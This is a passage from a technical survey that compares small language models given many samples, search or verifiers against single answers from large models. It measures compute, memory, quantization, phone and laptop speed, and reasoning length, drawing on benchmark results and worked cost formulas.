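The 3B model with search scores 3.8 points higher than a single answer from the 72B model and 4.2 points lower than the 72B model with search. Taking a plain vote among the 72B model's answers, which needs no reward model, brings it to within half a point of the 3B model with search.

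Liu and colleagues report no voting or search results for the 405B model, but we can guess its voting score from their table. Its greedy score of 71.4% falls between those of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, which gained 13 and 7 points from voting. A similar gain would put the 405B model at 78% to 84%, above the 3B system's 75.6%. If the 3B system used a 72B reward model and the published compute total left it out, the 3B system's full compute would be enough for about 17 votes from the 405B model.

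The 7B model's result is the most favourable to small models, because it solves only four fewer problems than the 72B model. But its 91.0% depends on the 72B reward model, so the system still needs a 72B model. With a 7B reward model it scores 88.0%. If both generators use the 72B reward model, the compute per scored token is proportional to 7 + 72 for the small generator and 72 + 72 for the large one. A sample from the large generator then takes only 1.8 times as much compute as one from the small generator, not ten times.

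Liu and colleagues report that search with the 7B model is 35.9 times more efficient than a majority vote. If that figure counts only the 7B model's tokens, including the 72B reward model multiplies the compute per searched token by 11.3 and reduces the advantage to about threefold.

#### Tuning only one side

The small systems also benefited from a choice among many configurations, which the large model did not have. Liu and colleagues define the best strategy for a problem as the one most likely to produce the correct answer, and they group problems by how often the model solves them in one try. Both steps require the answer key. Liu and colleagues describe no separate problems for choosing the reward model and search method, so the reported scores appear to be the best results on the test problems. Seven reward models and three search methods give 21 combinations, before counting budgets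 and voting rules.

Picking the best of many setups inflates a score, especially on a small test. If ten setups each have a 20% chance of solving any given AIME problem, the best of the ten will on average score about 32% on 30 problems. This 12-point gain is larger than would be expected in practice, because setups that share a model tend to solve the same problems. Still, it exceeds the 6.7-point lead of the 3B system over the 405B model on AIME. A fairer design would choose the settings for both models on one set of problems and report results on another.

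### Reward models built for one kind of problem

All seven reward models were trained on solutions to mathematics problems, including some from MATH, so they are well suited to MATH-500. Even there, with Llama-3.1-8B, search guided by three of the older reward models did worse than majority voting, which uses no reward model. Search guided by the newer ones improved steadily with the budget. On AIME, coverage rose a lot as the budget grew, but the accuracy of the chosen answers improved only moderately.

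A reward model can give a wrong answer a high score. In one example, Liu and colleagues ran beam search on a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. They used two 8B reward models built on the same base model but trained on different solutions. One steered the search to 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6, and the other steered it to the correct answer, 2220. Each gave the final step of its solution a score of 0.81.

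The search that found the right answer used 2,419 tokens, while the other used 890. This was typical of the two reward models. With the same model and the same nominal budget, searches guided by one used nearly twice as many tokens as searches guided by the other, probably because it was trained on longer solutions. Two systems with 256 candidates each may therefore use very different amounts of compute, so a fair comparison has to count tokens.

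Step length can also distort the scores. In another example, two correct solutions to the same problem ended in steps of 31 and 283 tokens. The short step scored 0.68 and the long one 0.12.

Once the search is over, the reward model may add little to the final choice. In one test on MATH-500, a plain vote over the finished solutions scored 86.8% with one reward model guiding the search and 87.6% with another, while the best rule that used the reward model's scores reached 87.0% and 87.8%. Kuang, Wang and colleagues, in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, also note that voting sometimes beats standard selection by reward model, and they derive a weighted combination of both signals as the best rule.

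Liu and colleagues leave programming and chemistry to future work, so their results do not show that a similar gain is possible in fields that lack a good reward model.

### The case for comparing with a single answer

Many users of a very large model would realistically take a single answer from it, because a search with 256 candidates on the 405B model would take about 10²⁰ FLOPs on MATH-500, which few of them would pay for. Liu and colleagues also report a result that weakens their headline claim. The gain from search over one greedy answer shrinks as models grow, from 155% for the 1B model to 9.5% for the 72B model.

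The case for taking many samples from a small model is stronger when the comparison uses waiting time on an idle machine, because a model reads finished text much faster than it writes it. At the rated speeds of an H100 chip, the 3B model could write 256 solutions of 375 tokens in about 0.7 seconds, and a 7B reward model could read them in another 1.4 seconds. The 405B model needs 810 GB for its weights, which takes at least 11 of these chips, and it would take about 23 seconds to write one answer of 1,050 tokens.

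Real systems run slower than this, and beam search loses time because every candidate must wait for the scores at each step. But the gap is so wide that the small system would probably still be much faster. Even with the 72B reward model, scoring would take about 14 chip-seconds of arithmetic, compared with roughly 250 chip-seconds for the 405B answer. On a full server, FLOPs are again the basis for comparison, and the result depends on the reward model's size.

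### Verifiers that write out their checks

The reward models discussed so far only read a solution and output scores. A generative reward model instead writes out reasoning about whether the solution is correct and ends with a verdict of yes or no. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", and the system can average the scores from several checks of each solution. These checks are often more accurate, but they take much more compute because the model has to generate the reasoning.

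Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put that compute into the budget. They used the same model size to write solutions and to check them, so the cost of a system, measured in solutions, is

cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. For verifiers they had trained, they set λ to 2, because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution.

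With a verifier checking each solution 32 times, Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, so the system uses about 16 times as much compute as voting. Using fewer checks reduces the total, but the verifier still needs eight times as much compute to match voting.

The pattern held for other models and tasks. The table lists compute as a multiple of the amount majority voting needs to reach its best score.

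| Model and benchmark | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted only | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted only | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
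| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted only | not given | 2.5% | 256× |

Several of these gains are small in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test used 64, so the two smallest gains there are about two problems each. The large gain on AIME came from an 8B model with a low starting score. On MATH, the verifier also helped most on the hardest problems, by up to 30% relative to voting.

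For the 8B model, a verifier trained on checks written by GPT-4o needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. Singhi and colleagues suggest that better verifiers could make this approach competitive at lower compute budgets.

They also measured how to divide a growing budget between writing solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With 16 times the compute, a system should therefore write about five times as many solutions and check each one about three times as often.

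The compute formula from Singhi and colleagues applies directly here, although they did not compare small models with large ones. One 70B answer takes as much arithmetic as 8.75 answers of the same length from an 8B model. If the 8B model checks each solution once, and each check takes twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), it can produce just under three checked solutions for the same compute. With four checks, one 8B solution takes as much compute as nine unchecked ones, slightly more than the 70B answer.

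## Equal memory: smaller or compressed models with more tries

On a laptop or phone, memory often limits which model can run more than processing speed does. If a model's weights don't fit in memory, the machine has to fetch part of them from disk at each step, which is far slower. The 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 65.5 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the 7B version takes 15.2 GB. A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold the 7B model at that precision but not the 32B one. With only one user, the laptop also has idle processing capacity that it can use to draw extra samples from the small model.

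### What quantization does

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A common 4-bit format splits the weights into groups of 32 and keeps one 16-bit scale per group. Each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and multiplying that number by the scale approximately recovers the weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 3 and comes back as 0.03. Each group takes 16 bytes for the weights and 2 for the scale, an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision, so the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B takes 19.3 GB, a little more than a quarter of the original size.

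A compressed model's accuracy depends heavily on how many weights share a scale. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500. The version that shares each scale across a small group of weights solved 15.9% of the problems. The version built for the chip maker's own software, which shares each scale across a much larger group, solved 2.1%.

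Quantizing the weights saves memory but not arithmetic. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Bits Are Equal* that the chip has to convert the weights back before it multiplies, so any gain in speed comes from moving fewer bytes. The gain can disappear when many samples run together. In tests by Galanti and colleagues on a B200 chip, a 4-bit 7B model was as fast as the 16-bit version on MBPP+ with one try per prompt, but only about half as fast with eight.

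### Eight tries from a 7B model against one from a 32B model

Galanti and colleagues measured how far extra tries can make up for a smaller memory budget. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder models from 1.5B to 32B on HumanEval+, MBPP+, recent LiveCodeBench problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require functions from many libraries. Each model in the main comparison wrote 50 programs per problem.

The system ran a set of visible tests on the candidate programs and returned the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token. If none passed, it returned the program with the highest average among all of them. The returned program was then graded on separate tests. BigCodeBench has no separate public tests, so the researchers split each problem's tests into a visible part and a hidden part.

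The table compares eight tries from the smaller models with one from the 32B model, all at 16-bit precision:

| Benchmark | Problems | 32B, one try | 3B, eight tries | 7B, eight tries | 14B, eight tries | Speed of 7B system relative to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 378 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 85.1% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 27.1% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 5.9× |
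| BigCodeBench | 1,034 | 56.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 1.3× |

The 7B system roughly matches the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and is more accurate on the other two benchmarks. It needs about 4.3 times less memory for weights and cache, and uses 1.3 to 6.7 times less energy. The 14B model is even more accurate, but with eight tries it takes longer than the 32B model on BigCodeBench.

The 32B model's single try is a random sample at temperature 0.8, so a greedy answer might have scored higher. The single try also couldn't benefit from the tests. With eight tries, the 32B model reaches 81.8% on MBPP+, 89.0% on HumanEval+, 35.1% on LiveCodeBench and 67.1% on BigCodeBench. The extra cache takes only 0.4 to 1.3 GB. Someone with enough memory for the 32B model gets better results by sampling it repeatedly, except on HumanEval+, where the two are level.

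### The same comparison at equal arithmetic

Eight 7B tries compare favourably with one 32B try on memory and time, but they take about 1.75 times the arithmetic if all answers are equally long. Four tries would take slightly less arithmetic than the 32B answer. With four, the 7B model scores 77.0% on MBPP+, 87.8% on HumanEval+, 24.2% on LiveCodeBench and 59.4% on BigCodeBench, so it leads on two benchmarks and trails on two.

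The two models' answers differed in length, though. Galanti and colleagues list the cache each model needs for different numbers of tries, from which the answer lengths can be calculated. On LiveCodeBench, the 32B model's cache grows from 0.33 GB with one try to 9.46 GB with 50. Dividing the increase by 49 tries and by 256 KiB per token gives about 710 tokens per answer. The same calculation for the 7B model, at 56 KiB per token, gives about 270. The table repeats the calculation for each benchmark, counts the prompt once, and interpolates the 7B model's accuracy at the number of tries where both models use the same amount of arithmetic.

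| Benchmark | Tokens per 7B answer | Tokens per 32B answer | 7B tries at equal arithmetic | 7B accuracy, interpolated | 32B, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 270 | 260 | 5 | 77% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 260 | 420 | 10 | 90% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 270 | 710 | 19 | 30% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 280 | 210 | 7 | 62% | 56.6% |

At equal arithmetic, the 7B model is therefore about level on MBPP+ and ahead on the other three. The measured speeds are consistent with these lengths. The 7B system's advantage was greatest on LiveCodeBench, where the 32B model wrote much more, and smallest on BigCodeBench, where the 32B model wrote less. The leads on the smaller benchmarks are uncertain. For 50 tries from the 7B model against one from the 32B model, the 95% intervals on the difference are ±3.5 to ±4.8 points, which is more than the LiveCodeBench lead in the table.

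### Recovering before the time runs out

The small model saves time as well as memory if K_rec, the number of tries it needs to match the large model's single try, is below K_sys, the number beyond which it is slower. For 7B against 32B on a B200 with 60 prompts at once, the formula for K_sys gives 22 tries. Running times measured on MBPP+ give a similar estimate. The 7B system is 2.0 times as fast with eight tries, and at the measured rate of growth its running time would equal the 32B model's at about 18 tries.

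K_rec is harder to determine because Galanti and colleagues tested only certain numbers of tries. On MBPP+, the 7B model with eight tries scores 0.1 points below the 32B model, so the strict rule raises its K_rec from eight to 16, the next number tested. A difference that small could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

The researchers also timed models on Apple computers with 64 GB of memory and either an M3 Max chip or the newer M5 Pro. These chips have less spare arithmetic capacity relative to their memory speed than a B200. The large model here was the 14B version, and each small model drew just enough tries to match one try from it. Values above 1 mean the small model was faster.

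| Benchmark | Small model | Tries to match one 14B try | Speed on M3 Max | Speed on M5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 7B | 2 | 2.14× | 2.36× |
| MBPP+ | 7B | 2 | 2.12× | 2.15× |
| BigCodeBench | 7B | 2 | 1.78× | 1.77× |
| LiveCodeBench | 7B | 4 | 1.46× | 1.66× |
| HumanEval+ | 3B | 4 | 2.21× | 2.44× |
| BigCodeBench | 3B | 4 | 2.05× | 2.43× |
| MBPP+ | 3B | 8 | 0.76× | 0.98× |
| LiveCodeBench | 3B | 16 | 0.53× | 0.68× |

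Every small model that recovered within four tries was faster and used less energy than the 14B model. With eight tries, the 3B model was about as fast as the 14B model on the M5 Pro and slower on the M3 Max, and it used more energy on both machines. With 16 tries, it was clearly slower and used clearly more energy. It still needed less than a quarter of the memory in almost every case, so it is useful to someone who can't run the 14B model.

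### A 27B model in four gigabytes

A more extreme test keeps the number of parameters but stores each one in fewer bits. PrismML, a company that grew out of Caltech research, compressed Qwen3.6-27B to roughly one bit per weight (Quartz, *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*). In the files that Galanti and colleagues used, the weights shrink from 54.7 GB to 3.8 GB.

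| Benchmark | 16-bit, one try | One-bit, one try | Tries for one-bit model to match | Solved at least once in 50 tries, 16-bit | Solved at least once in 50 tries, one-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 2 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 4 | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 2 | 70.8% | 72.3% |

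Compression lowers the chance of success on each try, but the one-bit model can still solve nearly all the problems that the original can, so a few tries recover the loss. The LiveCodeBench scores are a weaker test of this because only about a quarter of the answers from either version put the program in the format the grader expected, and the others all failed. On that benchmark, extra tries help partly by giving the model more chances to format its answer correctly.

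The one-bit model used one-fourteenth of the original's memory, but with one try each on HumanEval+, it was only 1.3 times as fast. With the two or four tries it needed, it was slower than the original on three of the four benchmarks.

On the Apple computers, Galanti and colleagues compared four tries from a one-bit model with one try from the 16-bit original. The one-bit model generated about 3.5 times as many tokens per second as the original on the M3 Max, and 6.6 to 6.9 times as many on the M5 Pro. Because four tries need about four times the tokens, the one-bit system ran at 0.83 to 0.87 times the original's speed on the M3 Max and 1.58 to 1.67 times its speed on the M5 Pro. The original overflowed onto disk in every test, but the researchers could not say how much this or any other single factor contributed to the reversal.

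### Phones

Phone chips increasingly include a neural processing unit (NPU), hardware built to multiply matrices. The Qualcomm Snapdragon NPU that Hao and colleagues studied multiplies 16-bit numbers in 32-by-32 blocks. A model that writes one answer fills one row of the block and leaves the other 31 unused. Generating extra samples in parallel can fill those rows while adding almost no matrix multiplication time.

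On MATH-500 and GSM8K, best-of-n with a 1.5B reward model raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy above the 3B model's ordinary accuracy, and the 3B model's above the 7B's. With eight samples at once, the 1.5B model used less energy than the 3B model with one, at similar accuracy. The speed gain was smaller than the phone's matrix unit alone would allow, because the last step of generating each token, computing a score for every word in the vocabulary, ran on its ordinary processor. With 16 samples, that step took about half the running time or more.

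The 1.5B model took about 1.3 GiB of memory and the 3B model 2.4 GiB. The NPU on the older Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 can address only 2 GiB, so the 3B model could not run on it. The 1.5B figure, however, covers only the model that writes the answers. A phone that also kept the 1.5B reward model loaded would need about as much memory as the 3B model. Some of the accuracy results also came from a server rather than a phone.

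Memory speed also limits how fast one-bit models can generate text. The phone chip in this study reads about 60 GB per second, so reading 3.8 GB of weights for every token would cap the one-bit 27B model at about 16 tokens per second. PrismML reports 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro.

### Lost reliability and lost reach

Extra tries can help a small model catch up with a large one on problems it solves less often, but not on problems it can't solve at all.

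Galanti and colleagues separate the two by comparing accuracy on one try with coverage after 50:

| Benchmark | One try, 3B | One try, 32B | Coverage at 50, 3B | Coverage at 50, 7B | Coverage at 50, 14B | Coverage at 50, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 61.6% | 77.9% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 77.4% | 85.1% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 41.3% | 56.6% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
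| LiveCodeBench | 9.5% | 27.1% | 30.3% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 42.9% |

On BigCodeBench, the 7B model is 8.7 points behind the 32B model on one try but 1.4 points ahead after 50 tries. On LiveCodeBench, it is still 5.7 points behind after 50 tries. The 3B model is further behind, and a perfect selector would not close the gap. Extra size helps on the harder contest problems in LiveCodeBench, as it does in the Code Llama results on APPS.

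Models with equal coverage can still get different results. On BigCodeBench, the 3B and 32B models have almost the same coverage after 50 tries, but selecting a program with the visible tests gives a correct one for 64.7% of problems with the 3B model and 69.7% with the 32B. Stroebl and colleagues similarly found on other benchmarks that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models.

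Other ways of making a model small can hurt performance more. Minitron-8B was made by removing parts of a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. Even with 50 tries, it scored 10 points lower on HumanEval+ than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did with one. By contrast, Granite-Code-3B with 50 tries beat Granite-Code-34B with one try on all three benchmarks used to compare them. These models also differ in training, so the results do not isolate the effect of the compression method.

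### Compressing the large model instead

A person with 20 GB to spare does not have to choose a small model. The 32B model fits at 4-bit precision, and it too can draw many tries. The table gives the accuracy after 50 tries, with the visible tests choosing the program:

| Model and precision | Weights | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 4-bit | 2.1 GB | 77.5% | 89.6% | 28.6% | 64.4% |
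| 7B, 4-bit | 5.6 GB | 79.9% | 87.8% | 31.4% | 67.9% |
| 7B, 16-bit | 15.2 GB | 78.6% | 90.9% | 33.7% | 67.8% |
| 32B, 4-bit | 19.3 GB | 79.9% | 90.2% | 40.6% | 69.8% |
| 32B, 16-bit | 65.5 GB | 82.9% | 89.3% | 38.3% | 69.7% |

The 4-bit 32B model does as well as the 16-bit version on three benchmarks and 3 points worse on MBPP+. It takes 4 GB more memory than the 16-bit 7B model and scores 7 points higher on LiveCodeBench, with little difference on the other benchmarks. The 16-bit 32B model takes 4.3 times as much memory as the 16-bit 7B model, but the 4-bit 32B model takes only about 1.3 times as much. The 4-bit 7B model is a better comparison for the 4-bit 32B model, since it loses little accuracy and takes less than a third of the memory.

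A mixture of experts is another option at this size. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B has 30.5B parameters but uses 3.3B for each token. At 4 bits it takes 16.8 GB and solves 41.1% of LiveCodeBench with 50 tries, compared with 33.7% for the 16-bit 7B model. It also needs less than half as much arithmetic per token. It is newer, so part of its lead may come from better training.

### When the model writes its own tests

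The results so far depend on tests that someone else wrote. Galanti and colleagues also had the 4-bit 7B model write tests from the problem description. They then used a method called CodeT, which groups programs that behave alike on those tests and uses the agreement to choose one. With 50 tries, the 7B model scored 78.6% on MBPP+, 83.5% on HumanEval+, 28.0% on LiveCodeBench and 53.5% on BigCodeBench. These scores ranged from 3.2 points below to 0.9 points above what the 32B model scored with a single answer. The 7B model's weights took about a twelfth as much memory as the 32B model's.

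The loss compared with human-written tests was largest on BigCodeBench, where the public tests gave 67.9%. To find out why, the researchers drew 500 programs per problem from the 7B model and split the failures into three causes. The table gives percentages of all problems:

| Benchmark | CodeT chose correctly | CodeT missed a distinction the tests made | Tests could not tell right from wrong | No correct program in 500 |
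|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

Better tests would help most on BigCodeBench, where many right and wrong programs gave the same results on every generated test. On LiveCodeBench, most failures come from a lack of correct programs, so only a better generator would help much. The time and energy figures for the 7B system leave out writing and running these tests, so a user without public tests would likely save less.

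### Long answers use up the memory

The programs in these experiments are short, so eight 7B answers to an MBPP+ problem add only 0.13 GB of cache. Reasoning models can need more memory for the cache than for the weights. Kim and colleagues studied this with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. At 4 bits, the 4B model's weights take 2.5 GB, but one answer of 30,000 tokens takes 4.1 GB of cache and 16 answers take 65.9 GB. The weights and 16 answers together take 68.4 GB, almost exactly what the 32B model needs at 16 bits for one answer of the same length.

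They tried more than 1,700 combinations of model size, precision, answer length, number of votes and cache compression. To control length, they forced each model to keep reasoning up to a set number of tokens and then to answer. Below about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of a 4B model at 8 bits, extra memory did more good as a bigger or more precise model than as longer answers or more votes. Above that size, longer answers and more votes did more good. Some of their pairs with roughly equal memory illustrate the change:

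| Benchmark and memory | More memory for weights | Accuracy | More memory for text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 6.2 GB | Qwen3-4B, 8-bit, 14,000 tokens | 61.7% | Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit, 22,000 tokens | 42.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, 10.5 GB | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit, 6,000 tokens | 26.8% | Qwen3-4B, 16-bit, 22,000 tokens | 65.0% |
| AIME 2025, 6.8 GB | OpenReasoning-7B, 4-bit, one answer of 26,000 tokens | 61.8% | OpenReasoning-1.5B, 16-bit, eight votes of 18,000 tokens | 44.4% |
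| AIME 2025, 31 GB | OpenReasoning-14B, 16-bit, one answer of 14,000 tokens | 52.5% | OpenReasoning-7B, 16-bit, 12 votes of 26,000 tokens | 81.1% |

The last pair overstates the case for the smaller model, because 16-bit weights leave the 14B model little room for text. At 8 bits, its weights would shrink from 27.5 GB to 15.5 GB, and the freed memory would hold several more answers.

More votes improved the trade-off only for models above the threshold. The best setups used four to seven votes with 16 to 29 GB of memory, and eight or more above that. A 7B reward model was not worth the memory, because it improved accuracy only marginally and took 13.3 GB, enough to cache three more 30,000-token answers from Qwen3-8B.

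Kim and colleagues' results favour 4-bit weights less than the programming results above do. On AIME 2025, an 8-bit 8B model consistently beat a 4-bit 14B model, and the 4-bit 32B model did worse than an 8-bit 14B model that used no more memory. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, 4 bits was generally the best choice. So a 4-bit version of a larger model is a safer choice for recalling facts than for long calculations.

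All these models were compressed only after training. For models that adapt to low precision during training, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that fewer bits and more parameters are generally better at a fixed weight memory. Its matched models have 4B parameters at 16 bits, about 12B at 4 bits and about 31B at one bit. The 31B model needs nearly eight times as many multiplications per token as the 4B one, even though their weights take up the same memory.

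Compressing the cache makes room for more samples. One method, eviction, discards the less useful tokens from the cache as the answer grows. With the cache limited to 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all its accuracy on AIME 2025, and its cache stopped growing at about 1.1 GB per answer. A device with 8 GB free could then generate four long answers at once with the 4-bit version, instead of one with a full cache.

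## Reasoning models and agents: when answers differ greatly in length

Counting samples is a fair way to compare compute only when both models write answers of similar length. Reasoning models break that condition because some write far more than others before answering. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), Qwen3-32B wrote about 11,200 tokens per answer on competition mathematics and graduate science questions. A short solution to a MATH problem takes about 375 tokens, so one of these long answers takes about as much compute as 30 short ones from the same model.

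The cost ratio therefore has to include length:

r = (large model's FLOPs per token × its tokens per answer) / (small model's FLOPs per token × its tokens per answer)

Users of a paid service can compare models by price per token instead of FLOPs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon cost the same per token, but on *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analog circuits, Carbon writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. One Carbon answer therefore costs as much as three or four from Argon.

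### How success falls as problems grow

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured both success and answer length on problems whose size they could control. They used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, from 1.5B to 70B, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate its large reasoning model R1. The four tasks were adding n whole numbers, checking whether n brackets are correctly nested, checking whether a string of n digits has an even number of ones, and picking out the element at a given position in a list of n. Every model answered 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes from 2 to 500.

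Success fell roughly exponentially with problem size. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance of a correct answer is about

p = exp(−n / s)

where s is the decay scale, the size at which success has dropped to about 37%. A constant error rate per step, as in Siraj and Barbati's calculation for long tasks, would produce this curve. If a model gets each step right with probability q, then s = −1/ln q. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) treats this as an optimistic estimate, because an early mistake usually spoils the later steps too.

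The table gives the fitted decay scales for addition, and the fitted length of a correct answer to a problem with about 120 numbers.

| Model | Decay scale | Tokens in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26 | 20,800 |
| 7B | 67 | 3,400 |
| 14B | 131 | 11,700 |
| 32B | 212 | 4,500 |
| 70B | 363 | 9,000 |

The decay scale grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it handle addition problems about 1.6 times as long. Results on the other tasks were less regular. On the list task, the decay scale was 615 for the 14B model but only 287 for the 32B model.

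The length of correct answers showed no clear trend with model size, though it varied sixfold between models. On addition, a correct answer from the 1.5B model takes about a third more compute than one from the 7B model because it is longer. The estimate of the 1.5B model's answer length is uncertain because that model rarely solves problems with 120 numbers, and a simpler fit makes the compute per correct answer about the same for both models. Either way, at equal compute, the 1.5B model gets no extra samples to make up for its lower success rate.

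### The problem size at which the lead changes

The exponential curve leads to a simple formula for the crossover. When successes are rare, the number of small-model samples that match one from the large model, K, is roughly the ratio of the two success rates:

K ≈ p_large / p_small = exp(n × (1/s_small − 1/s_large))

This number grows exponentially with problem size, while the cost ratio r stays the same. The two are equal at

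n* = ln r / (1/s_small − 1/s_large)

Suppose the small model has a decay scale of 10, the large one has 20, and r is 8. Then n* = 2.08 / (0.1 − 0.05), or about 42. With a perfect checker, the success rates around that point are:

| Problem size | Small, one sample | Small, eight samples | Large, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 68.8% | 36.8% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
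| 60 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In the table, the lead changes at a size of about 40, just below n*, because the approximation for K is slightly inaccurate when success is common. n* is exact for systems that stop at their first correct answer.

The crossover n* rises slowly as the compute per large answer increases. Doubling r from 8 to 16 raises n* only from 42 to 55. At a size of 80, the small model would need about 55 samples to match one from the large model.

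Laber and colleagues found that the decay scale grows as size to the power 0.69. As a rule of thumb, if that rate holds and answers are equally long, a model half the size of another has the advantage until its own success rate falls to about 16%, and a model a tenth of the size has it until about 6%. Because the decay scale grows more slowly than the number of parameters, the small model keeps its advantage at lower success rates than it would if the two grew in proportion.

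For addition, the formula gives a crossover between the 7B and 70B models at about 190 numbers if their answers are equally long. But the 70B model's correct answers are about 2.7 times as long as the 7B model's, which raises r from 10 to 27 and moves the crossover to about 270. Ignoring length would therefore wrongly favor the 70B model on problems with between about 190 and 270 numbers.

The formula assumes a sound checker and a success rate that falls towards zero. On yes-or-no tasks, the larger models instead levelled off near 50%, the score for guessing, while the smaller ones fell towards zero because they often gave no answer. The formula also assumes that all problems of one size are equally hard for a given model and that its attempts at a problem are independent. Laber and colleagues did not test this, because they measured success over many different problems. If some problems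 of the same size are much harder than others, extra samples help less and the lead changes sooner. The 70B model is based on Llama and the others on Qwen, so part of the difference between them may come from the starting model rather than size.

### One long answer or many shorter ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long line of reasoning or several shorter ones. Researchers have compared the two at equal token counts, with conflicting results.

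In two studies of reasoning models on mathematics, several separate attempts did better than one extended attempt or a sequence of attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three models with a fixed budget on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Making a model continue a single line of reasoning could lower accuracy, while splitting the same budget among parallel attempts maintained or improved it, in one case by 10.1% over ordinary use. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a majority vote over independent attempts beat attempts that build on each other, for two 14B models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025.

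Longer reasoning beat voting over shorter answers for models that do not think at length by default. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on GPQA Diamond with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Having the model refine one answer repeatedly beat a vote over independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sampled short answers from a version of Gemma3 that answers without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer. On a task with many dependent steps, a vote over the short answers was only slightly better than a single short answer, and worse than either one reasoned answer or one short answer from a larger model.

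These results are compatible if extra length helps until a model has done the reasoning it needs, and more attempts help after that. *Concise-9B* reports two findings that fit this reading. When two answers to the same hard problem disagreed, the shorter one was right in 60% of 387 pairs. A larger token limit still improved accuracy, because it let long answers finish.

A token limit can decide which model looks better. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored six reasoning models under limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens by cutting off answers they had already generated. Accuracy dropped substantially under tight limits, and models with shorter reasoning tended to lose less. A fair comparison of a small and a large model needs limits high enough for both to finish, and a count of the tokens each one used.

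### Eight reasoning and chat models compared

Agarwal and colleagues compared ways of spending tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond with eight open models. Their abstract gives the range as 7B to 235B, but the smallest model they list has 32B parameters, and one of the others, DeepSeek-R1, has 671B. They tried four methods, with eight samples or a beam of eight:

- a majority vote over all the answers
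- a vote over only the answers that finish first
- a vote over only the longest answers
- beam search, here keeping the partial answers that the model itself considers most probable

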